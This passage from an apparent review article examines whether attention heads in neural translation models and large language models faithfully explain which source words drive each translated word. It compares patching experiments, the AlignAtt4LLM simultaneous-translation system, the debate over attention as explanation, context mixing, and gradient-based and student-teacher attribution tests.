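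If both lists have the same length, an index of 0.13 means that about 23% of the heads on one are also on the other. Two random lists of this size would share about 5% of their heads, for an index of 0.026. The two groups are mostly separate, as Lasnier and colleagues say, but they overlap several times more than expected by chance.

The researchers also added the heads' average outputs to the model while it read a sentence with no examples or instruction. With about 1% of the heads from each group, Gemma 3 translated about as well as it did with an explicit instruction, but using only one of the groups gave poor results. They then set the heads' outputs to zero in a prompt that contained an instruction. When the model translated from English, zeroing 1% of the language heads made it mix several languages in one sentence. When it translated into English, it still wrote in English, and zeroing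 the translation heads did far more damage. Zeroing the same number of random heads did much less harm in either case.

### Why patching finds different heads

Lasnier and colleagues looked for the token alignment heads that Liu and colleagues had identified in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, but did not find them among the heads that mattered in their own experiments. They attribute this to the different aims of the two searches.

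The missing overlap is unsurprising given the design of the patching, and it is no evidence that the token alignment heads are unimportant. The sentence to be translated is the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so the corruption removes no information about its words. The replacement is also an average over many prompts. An alignment head might supply information about "Hunger" in one sentence and "Preise" in another, and most of that information would disappear in the average. Such a head could be essential for writing "hungry" and still have a Δ near zero.

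Zhang and colleagues' heads support this reading. For English to Chinese in Llama 2, four of their top five were language heads in Lasnier and colleagues' test, as one would expect from prompts that differ in the name of the target language. Their eighth head was Lasnier and colleagues' third-ranked translation head, while Zhang and colleagues' most important head had almost no effect in the sentence test.

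Brinton and colleagues compared the probability of a correct translation after the right source sentence with its probability after a different one, for 56 language directions. They estimated each head's effect from gradients, which is much faster than patching heads one at a time. But they did this only at the last position before the translation begins, so the experiment misses heads that bring in a source word later in the translation.

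| Study | What selects a head | Does the source sentence change? | Is there a check of where the head points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Its largest weight is on the aligned token | No | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Its output matters when the target language is missing | No | Yes, but with one source word |
| Lasnier and colleagues | Its average output repairs the effect of bad examples | No | No |
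| Brinton and colleagues | Its output favours the translation of the right sentence | Yes | No |

A direct test would combine the first and last rows. The model would translate two sentences that differ in one word, such as "Er hat Hunger." and "Er hat Durst." ("he has thirst"), with "He is" given as the start of both translations. For each head that aligns to "Hunger" in the first sentence and "Durst" in the second, the test would copy the head's output at that step from the second run into the first. If the head passes on the word it aligns to, "thirsty" should become more probable relative to "hungry". Heads that align to other words would serve as the control. Since several heads may supply the same word, the test should also copy their outputs as a group.

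The rank and NLL test can use the same sentences. After picking a word within the source, the researcher would look up the ranks and NLLs of its accepted translations, as with an encoder–decoder model. None of the studies in the table reports these values, so the studies don't show whether heads in large language models also point at words whose translations could come next but don't.

### Using alignment heads in live translation

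*AlignAtt4LLM* relies on alignment heads to decide when to stop. It translates English talks into German, Italian or Chinese while the speaker is still talking, and it can't take back words that it has already shown. At regular intervals, it goes through these steps:

1. A speech recogniser updates the English transcript and estimates when each word ended.
2. Gemma 4 drafts up to 16 more tokens of the translation.
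3. For each drafted token, the system combines the weights of the eight selected heads, smooths them along the source sentence and finds the source word with the largest value.
4. If that word lies beyond what the speaker has finished saying, with a margin of one token, the system discards the drafted token and everything after it.

A drafted word that aligns to speech the speaker hasn't finished is likely to be a guess, so the rule withholds the word until the speaker finishes that part.

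For English to German, the faster setting scored 28.76 BLEU with a delay of 2.0 seconds, compared with 22.35 and 1.8 seconds for the competition organisers' baseline. Italian showed a similar gain. For Chinese, the system scored 36.01, below the baseline's 40.85, although Chinese had the highest Translation Score of the three pairs. The developers attribute part of this shortfall to Gemma 4's weaker Chinese. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they can't isolate the heads' contribution.

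A separate English–German run isolates the effect of the choice of heads. With the eight selected heads, the system scored 0.879 on XCOMET-XL, an automatic measure of translation quality on which higher is better, with a delay of 1.96 seconds. With all 336 heads, it scored 0.885 with a delay of 2.06 seconds. A 22-point difference in the Translation Score thus barely changed output quality, and the selected heads mainly saved time and computation. The stopping rule depends only on whether a word lies beyond the end of the finished speech, so many errors, such as a pick that is two words off in the middle of the sentence, don't change its decision.

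The system confirms that heads chosen on one set of sentences can locate the relevant part of the source in new talks, even from an imperfect transcript, so their high scores are unlikely to be an accident of the sentences used to select them. But the system only reads the heads' attention and never changes it, so it could succeed even if Gemma 4 doesn't use that attention to choose its words. It is also unclear how much of the benefit requires attention at all. Two further runs would help to settle that, one with eight random heads and one with a rule that always holds back the translation of the last few source words.

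## What the evidence says about how the model works

Suppose that just before a model writes "prices", one of its heads puts most of its weight on "Preise", and that this head outperforms every control. The attention weight does not establish that the model wrote "prices" because the head attended to "Preise". That conclusion requires separate evidence that the encoder's vector at the position of "Preise" contains information about that word, that the head passes this information on, and that "prices" would have been less likely without it.

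### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it describes what the model relied on. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) points out that an explanation can be one without the other. Attention weight on the source word "Hunger" while the model writes "hungry" looks convincing even if the head adds nothing to the layer's output. Weight on a full stop may accurately indicate that the head is contributing nothing at that step, even though it looks like a mistake.

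The alignment error rate (AER) measures plausibility, because it compares the model's links with links that people drew. In *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021) advise against using it to judge faithfulness, because explanations should be faithful for a model's mistakes as well as its correct decisions. If a model mistranslates a word because it relied on the wrong part of the sentence, a faithful head points to that part and the AER gets worse.

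Ranks and NLLs come from the model itself, so human opinion doesn't affect them, but they don't establish faithfulness either.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known arguments about whether attention is faithful concern text classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer on text classification, question answering and inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). According to *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), they found that attention weights agreed only weakly with two other measures of a word's importance, one based on gradients and one on leaving the word out.

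Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights, leaving the rest of the trained network as it was. In one experiment, they shuffled the weights. In another, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the prediction, and for many examples they found weights close to the maximum possible difference. If a network classifies a film review as positive whether its attention is on "brilliant" or on "and", they would not accept the attention on "brilliant" as the explanation.

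Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, instead set some of a classifier's attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and ran the final layer again. The rescaling kept the document's vector from shrinking in a way that never happened in training. They measured how many words they had to remove before the decision flipped. Ranking words by attention weight combined with its gradient predicted their importance better than ranking by weight alone. The test was lenient because it checked only whether attention identifies the important vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of what information those vectors already contained from other words.

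Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation*, mainly because Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them, so the alternative weights might be ones that no trained network would produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to match the original predictions while attending differently. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), this worked, but the resulting adversarial weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's did. Wiegreffe and Pinter also restricted the test to datasets where learned attention clearly beat equal weights, since attention can't explain much where it isn't needed. They then gave fixed attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. The original weights helped this network more than the adversarial ones did, so they contained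 information about which words mattered.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that earlier experiments had not ruled out attention as an explanation, though it isn't the only possible one. They did not conclude that it is a faithful explanation. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether an explanation has to be the only one. That requirement is too strict for a single head, because other heads may supply the same word.

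### Counterfactual attention in translation models

These results don't transfer directly to translation models, for reasons Moradi and colleagues gave in their 2019 study. A translation model produces a sequence, chooses each word from a whole vocabulary rather than a few labels, and has a decoder that also uses the words already written. When a model has only two labels to choose from, many different attention weights will lead to the same answer.

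Attention may also matter more when a task relates two texts. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary to more tasks. It found alternative attention weights for classification but not for question answering or inference. Those two tasks, like translation, relate two texts, but failing to find alternative weights doesn't prove that none exist.

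The objection to detached weights applies to any experiment that changes attention after training, including Sun and colleagues' copying. It is weaker in their case because their claim is about what attention does in one trained model, and changing the attention weights in that model tests this directly. The change could still give later stages unusual input, as removing heads could.

Moradi and colleagues ran such tests on their recurrent German–English translator. They changed the weights at one step at a time, kept the preceding words fixed and checked whether the model still chose the same word. Besides the shuffling described earlier, they tried several other changes:

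| Change to the attention weights | Function words kept | Content words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, with a different top word | 33% | 6% |
| Equal for all source words | 53% | 11% |
| Top word removed | 52% | 15% |
| Any of the three above | 68% | 21% |
| All weights set to zero | 9% | 0% |

In one example, the model wrote "accessible" with its attention on "verfügbar", the correct source word. It wrote "accessible" again when "verfügbar" had no weight and "alle" ("everyone") had the most.

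Function words made up 68% of the output, so the model kept about 53% of all words under at least one of the three interventions. Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention alone can't reliably explain a translator's decisions. They call the percentages lower bounds, because a wider search could find more alternative weights. But four out of five content words changed under all three interventions, which suggests that the model usually needed attention in roughly the right place to produce them.

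To produce function words, the model often needed information from the source sentence, but not from a particular position. More than half of these words stayed the same when the attention weights were equal, but only commas did when there was no attention. The end-of-sentence symbol stayed the same under at least one of the three changes 94% of the time. Among content words, "bit", "course" and "thank" stayed the same more than 80% of the time, probably because phrases such as "of course" make them easy to predict from their neighbours.

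The test detects only a change in the top word. If the probability of "accessible" fell from 0.9 to 0.4 but it remained the top word, the test would show no effect. For a claim about likely next words, that fall in probability is at least as important as a change in the top word.

#### Training a model to be more faithful

Moradi and colleagues (2021) scored models by the share of output words that change under all three of these interventions. A standard Czech–English model scored 78% for content words and 33% for function words. They then trained it further with a term that rewards the model for giving the original word a lower probability when the attention weights are wrong. The scores rose to 89% and 82%, with no loss of translation quality. Faithfulness therefore depends on training as well as architecture, and a positive result for one model doesn't guarantee the same for another.

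Rewarding more concentrated attention left the German–English scores about the same and lowered the Czech–English score for content words from 78% to 73%. Concentrated attention didn't make the weights more faithful here, even though it looks easier to interpret, so a head with 0.95 of its weight on one word needs the same tests as a head with 0.50.

Both studies used models with a single set of attention weights. Moradi and colleagues left Transformers for later because different heads may be faithful to different degrees. They expected larger models to be less faithful, since a stronger decoder is better at predicting the next word from the words before it.

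Evidence from language models supports measuring each head separately. Maka and colleagues distinguish three things people may mean by a head's function: that it attends to a word, that the model needs this attention, and that more of it would help. In the language model EuroLLM 1.7B, one head attends strongly to the position just before the source pronoun when the model is about to write the translated pronoun. When the researchers set this attention to values from 0.01 to 0.99, pronoun accuracy didn't change significantly. They suggest that other heads serve the same function. One of these attends to the pronoun itself. This position is more useful because, in a decoder-only model, the position before the pronoun can't contain information about it.

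### Context mixing

An encoder's vector can carry information about words other than the one at its position, which researchers call context mixing. A head can therefore attend to a position without using the word there.

In the "Er hat Hunger." example, the first head had weights of 0.05, 0.70 and 0.15 on the three words. Suppose we could divide each encoder vector into the shares that came from each word, with these invented results:

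| Encoder position | Head's weight | Share from "Er" | Share from "hat" | Share from "Hunger" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Er | 0.05 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| hat | 0.70 | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Hunger | 0.15 | 0% | 10% | 90% |

With aⱼ for the weight on position j and mⱼₖ for the share of that position's vector that came from word k, the weight that traces back to word k is

bₖ = Σⱼ aⱼ mⱼₖ

This gives 0.11 for "Er", 0.30 for "hat", 0.49 for "Hunger" and the remaining 0.10 for the end tokens. The head attends most to "hat" but gets the largest share of its information from "Hunger".

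Context mixing can make the rank and likelihood test score a head too low or too high. Here the test would look up "has", although the head may be supplying what the model needs for "hungry". In another sentence, a head could score well for attending to "Preise" even though the useful information at that position was about the verb.

Real encoders don't combine words by simple addition, so researchers have to estimate the shares by experiment. One method is Value Zeroing, which Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*. It sets the value vector of word k to zero, leaves the queries and keys unchanged, and recomputes the vector at position j. The score is

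Cⱼₖ = 1 − cos(xⱼ, xⱼ′)

where xⱼ is the original vector and xⱼ′ the new one. A score of zero means that the direction of the vector didn't change, so word k had little influence there.

The encoder's vectors aren't interchangeable, even though each mixes in information from other words. When Moradi and colleagues forced their recurrent translation model to attend only to the encoder's last vector, it kept 2% of content words and 20% of function words, so that vector evidently didn't contain enough information about the rest of the sentence. A Transformer encoder may mix information more, since every position can draw directly on every other.

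### Measuring the gap in speech models

Papi and colleagues, in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, measured both problems in models that turn speech into text. For each token of the output, they compared cross-attention with two maps of what mattered. The method works as follows:

1. Record the cross-attention weights as the model writes.
2. Blank out random parts of the audio's spectrogram, 20,000 times, and measure how much the probabilities of the next token change. This gives a map of the input's importance.
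3. Do the same with the encoder's output vectors, which gives a second map.
4. Compute the Pearson correlation between the attention weights and each map.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/p′), measures the change. Here p is a token's original probability, p′ is its probability after the blanking, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If attention matches the second map better than the first, context mixing is a likely reason, because the second map starts after the encoder has mixed the context.

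They trained an English speech recogniser with six decoder layers of eight heads. They also used two larger models, with 474 and 878 million parameters, that recognise English and Italian speech and translate between the two. These are the correlations with the input map for the English recogniser:

| Decoder layer | Weakest head | Strongest head | Average of the heads' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
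| 1 | −0.021 | 0.096 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.171 | 0.178 |
| 3 | 0.136 | 0.455 | 0.443 |
| 4 | 0.227 | 0.512 | 0.546 |
| 5 | 0.374 | 0.521 | 0.578 |
| 6 | 0.322 | 0.517 | 0.588 |

The average across heads correlates better with the importance map than the best single head does in every layer except the third. Papi and colleagues interpret the low scores of single heads as a sign of noise, but the correlations would show the same pattern if the heads attended to different candidate words. The importance map covers everything that affects the next-token probabilities, so one head could match only part of it, while an average of several heads could match more.

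With attention averaged over heads and layers, its correlations with the input map were mostly between 0.49 and 0.63 across the larger models. Its correlations with the map of the encoder's output ranged from 0.52 to 0.75 across all three models. Papi and colleagues summarise this as cross-attention capturing about 50% of input relevance and, at best, 52–75% of the relevance of the encoder's output. Those percentages are correlations multiplied by 100, but a correlation doesn't measure the share of relevance captured. Squaring 0.52 and 0.75 gives 27% and 56%, which are shares of variance the two measures have in common, not shares of relevance. The results do show a moderate to strong relationship between attention and relevance, and that context mixing explains only part of the gap between them.

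In a second test, which is easier to interpret, Papi and colleagues silenced the audio in steps of 5%, starting with the parts a map ranked as most important, and measured how quickly the transcript got worse. A higher score means that silencing the top-ranked parts harmed the transcript more. Cross-attention scored 41.2, compared with 52.9 for the input map at the same time resolution and 91.3 for the input map in full detail. Attention was therefore a useful guide to what the model relied on, but a weaker one than the input map.

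#### Limits for text translation

These figures are only a rough guide to text translation models. A speech recogniser writes words in the order it hears them, which makes its attention easier to match to the input. Correlations with the input map were lower for translation than for recognition of the same source language, at 0.49 to 0.55 for the larger models. Sound also has no natural division into words. Each attention weight covers a short stretch of audio, and compressing a detailed map to that resolution causes some of the mismatch.

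Training may also matter, because an extra objective made the encoder's vectors predict the transcript directly, which could keep them closer to the original sounds than in an ordinary text translator. Papi and colleagues also removed the beginning and end of each sequence and rescaled the weights to reduce the influence of tokens that attract attention regardless of content. A text study that kept the end tokens would probably find lower correlations.

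### Gradients instead of weights

A translation model computes its attention weights before it chooses a word, so the weights can't explain why it chose "yesterday" rather than "prices". Ding and colleagues therefore look for a measure that depends on the chosen word.

Gradients provide one. Every source word enters the encoder as a vector called an embedding. With wᵢ for the embedding of source word i and p(y) for the probability of target word y, Ding and colleagues define the saliency of the source word as

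ψ(i, y) = wᵢ · ∂p(y)/∂wᵢ

The saliency of source word i for target word y is how fast the probability of y would rise if the embedding of word i grew slightly longer. A negative value means that the source word makes y less likely. In one German–English example, "nur" ("only") had a strongly negative saliency for "should". An earlier method that ignored the sign had treated "nur" as important for "should", which would link the two words incorrectly.

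Raw gradients worked badly in Transformers because they describe only tiny changes and the network's response is very uneven. Their German–English AER was 77.7, compared with 53.4 for attention. Ding and colleagues then added random noise to the embeddings and averaged the gradients over 30 runs, which lowered the AER to 36.4, or to 26.6 when the model translated freely. Adding the same noise to attention gave 55.8, so smoothing alone doesn't explain the improvement. They tuned the noise on 30 of the test sentences, but the gain was similar in language pairs without tuning.

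The model therefore contains more information about word correspondence than its last-layer attention shows. AER measures agreement with human alignments, so this result doesn't show that saliency is more faithful than attention. Ding and colleagues advise against using word alignment to rank saliency methods, because alignments are ambiguous. They suggest simpler tasks with a clear answer, such as subject-verb agreement.

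Saliency would be a useful addition to the rank and likelihood test. At the start of translating "Gestern fielen die Preise.", a researcher could compute it separately for "yesterday" and "prices" and check that each depends on the expected source word. Because the gradient runs back through the encoder, it measures the influence of source words rather than encoder positions, which avoids context mixing. But it also runs through every head and layer, so to study one head, the researcher would take the gradient with respect to that head's attention weights, as Maka and colleagues did in language models. They found that such gradients could change sign within a single example as the attention increased, while averages over many examples were much more regular.

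### Testing explanations by teaching another model

Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared eight attribution methods, which score how much each input word contributed to each output word. Their idea was that a good set of scores should help a second model to translate. They computed the scores from a trained "teacher" translator and added them to the attention of an untrained "student". The student learned from 220,000 sentence pairs and also received the scores at test time. For German–English, these were the best BLEU scores with each method's results in the student's encoder:

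| Source of the scores | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8 |
| Gradient SHAP | 29.1 |
| Saliency | 33.8 |
| Gradient × activation, last encoder layer | 37.7 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.8 |
| Attention | 45.8 |

Random scores lowered BLEU to 23.0, so the gains depend on the content of the scores. However, the gains aren't improvements in ordinary translation, because Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed the scores from the correct translation, which gave the student information about the answer before it began translating.

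In a version closer to a test of faithfulness, the student had to reproduce the teacher's own translations. Attention raised the student's BLEU from 54.6 to 75.4, Value Zeroing raised it to 74.2, and the gradient methods again helped less. Attention was therefore useful for predicting the teacher's output, but this doesn't show that it describes how the teacher produced that output, because a correct word alignment from outside the teacher might also help the student.

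A further experiment supports this caution. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another Transformer to predict each method's scores from a sentence and its translation. The methods whose top three source words it predicted best also helped the student most, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97. A method may therefore do well on the test because a Transformer can easily use its scores, whether or not they are faithful.

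The results also depended on which part of the student received the scores. Adding them to the student's cross-attention rarely improved its translations and often made them worse. When the scores were the teacher's attention weights, German–English BLEU ranged from 15.7 to 25.6, depending on how Nourbakhsh and colleagues combined them with the student's own. They suspect that the scores, which are based on one fixed translation, mislead the student once it writes a different word. When mBART was the teacher, its attention gave a best score of 39.0, compared with 51.4 for Value Zeroing, because mBART's weights concentrate on the last source token.

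Attention outperformed gradients in Nourbakhsh and colleagues' study, the reverse of what Ding and colleagues found for alignments. The two studies measured different things, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues used mostly unsmoothed gradients without their signs. The lack of smoothing can't fully explain the difference, because Gradient SHAP, which also averages over noisy inputs, came last. Nourbakhsh and colleagues' study doesn't show whether individual heads align to particular source words, because it averaged the teacher's attention over all heads and layers.

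### Different words, different explanations

How well attention matches alignment depends on the kind of word the model is writing. Ghader and Monz measured this in recurrent German–English translators, using human alignments for 508 sentences. On average, 54% of the weight was on the aligned source words:

| Word being written | Weight on aligned words |
|---|---|
| Number | 73% |
| Noun | 68% |
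| Verb | 49% |
| Preposition or similar | 47% |
| Determiner | 45% |
| Pronoun | 45% |
| Particle | 36% |

Of the other 51% of the attention weight for verbs, 16% went to adverbs (including "not"), 14% to punctuation, and 9% each to auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects. Subjects and objects together therefore received about 9% of the total weight, only slightly more than the 7% that went to punctuation.

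Ghader and Monz conclude that translating verbs requires this extra attention. This is a reasonable guess, but the weak correlation between alignment and prediction for verbs can't establish it, because the decoder might also predict many verbs from the words it has already written. Tests by Moradi and colleagues in 2019 give some reason for doubt. When they kept the weight on the top source word and spread the rest evenly over the sentence, their model still produced 86% of its content words. The exact distribution of the smaller weights therefore seldom changed the word, although the 86% covers nouns as well as verbs.

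Attention often falls on the aligned noun, and in the recurrent translators this is probably important to the output. For function words, attention matches the alignment less often, and a change in attention is less likely to change the word the model writes. An average over all words would hide this difference, so a test of individual heads should report nouns, verbs and function words separately.

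### What each kind of evidence supports

The example in the table is a head that attends to "Preise" when "prices" is a possible next word. Each statement applies only to the model, layer and kind of word tested.

| Evidence | Strongest statement it supports |
|---|---|
| The head's largest weight is on "Preise" | The head gives more weight to this position than to any other |
| The head's links have a low AER | The head's attention agrees with how people match the words |
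| The head's candidate words have better ranks and NLLs than controls from the same sentence | The head tends to attend to words whose translations the model considers likely next |
| Attention correlates with a map of the input's importance | Attention tends to fall on parts of the input that affect the output |
| "Preise" has a high saliency for "prices" | A small change to the embedding of "Preise" would change the probability of "prices" |
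| The model still writes "prices" after the weights change | The model didn't need those exact weights to choose "prices" |
| The teacher's attention helps a student to reproduce its translations | The weights contain useful information about how the two sentences correspond |
| Replacing "Preise" with another noun changes the head's output, with its attention held fixed | The head receives information that depends on that noun |
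| Removing the head lowers the probability of "prices" more than that of other candidates | The head specifically supports "prices" at that step |
| Moving the head's attention from "Preise" to another source word makes that word's translation more probable and "prices" less so | Where the head attends affects which word the model favours |
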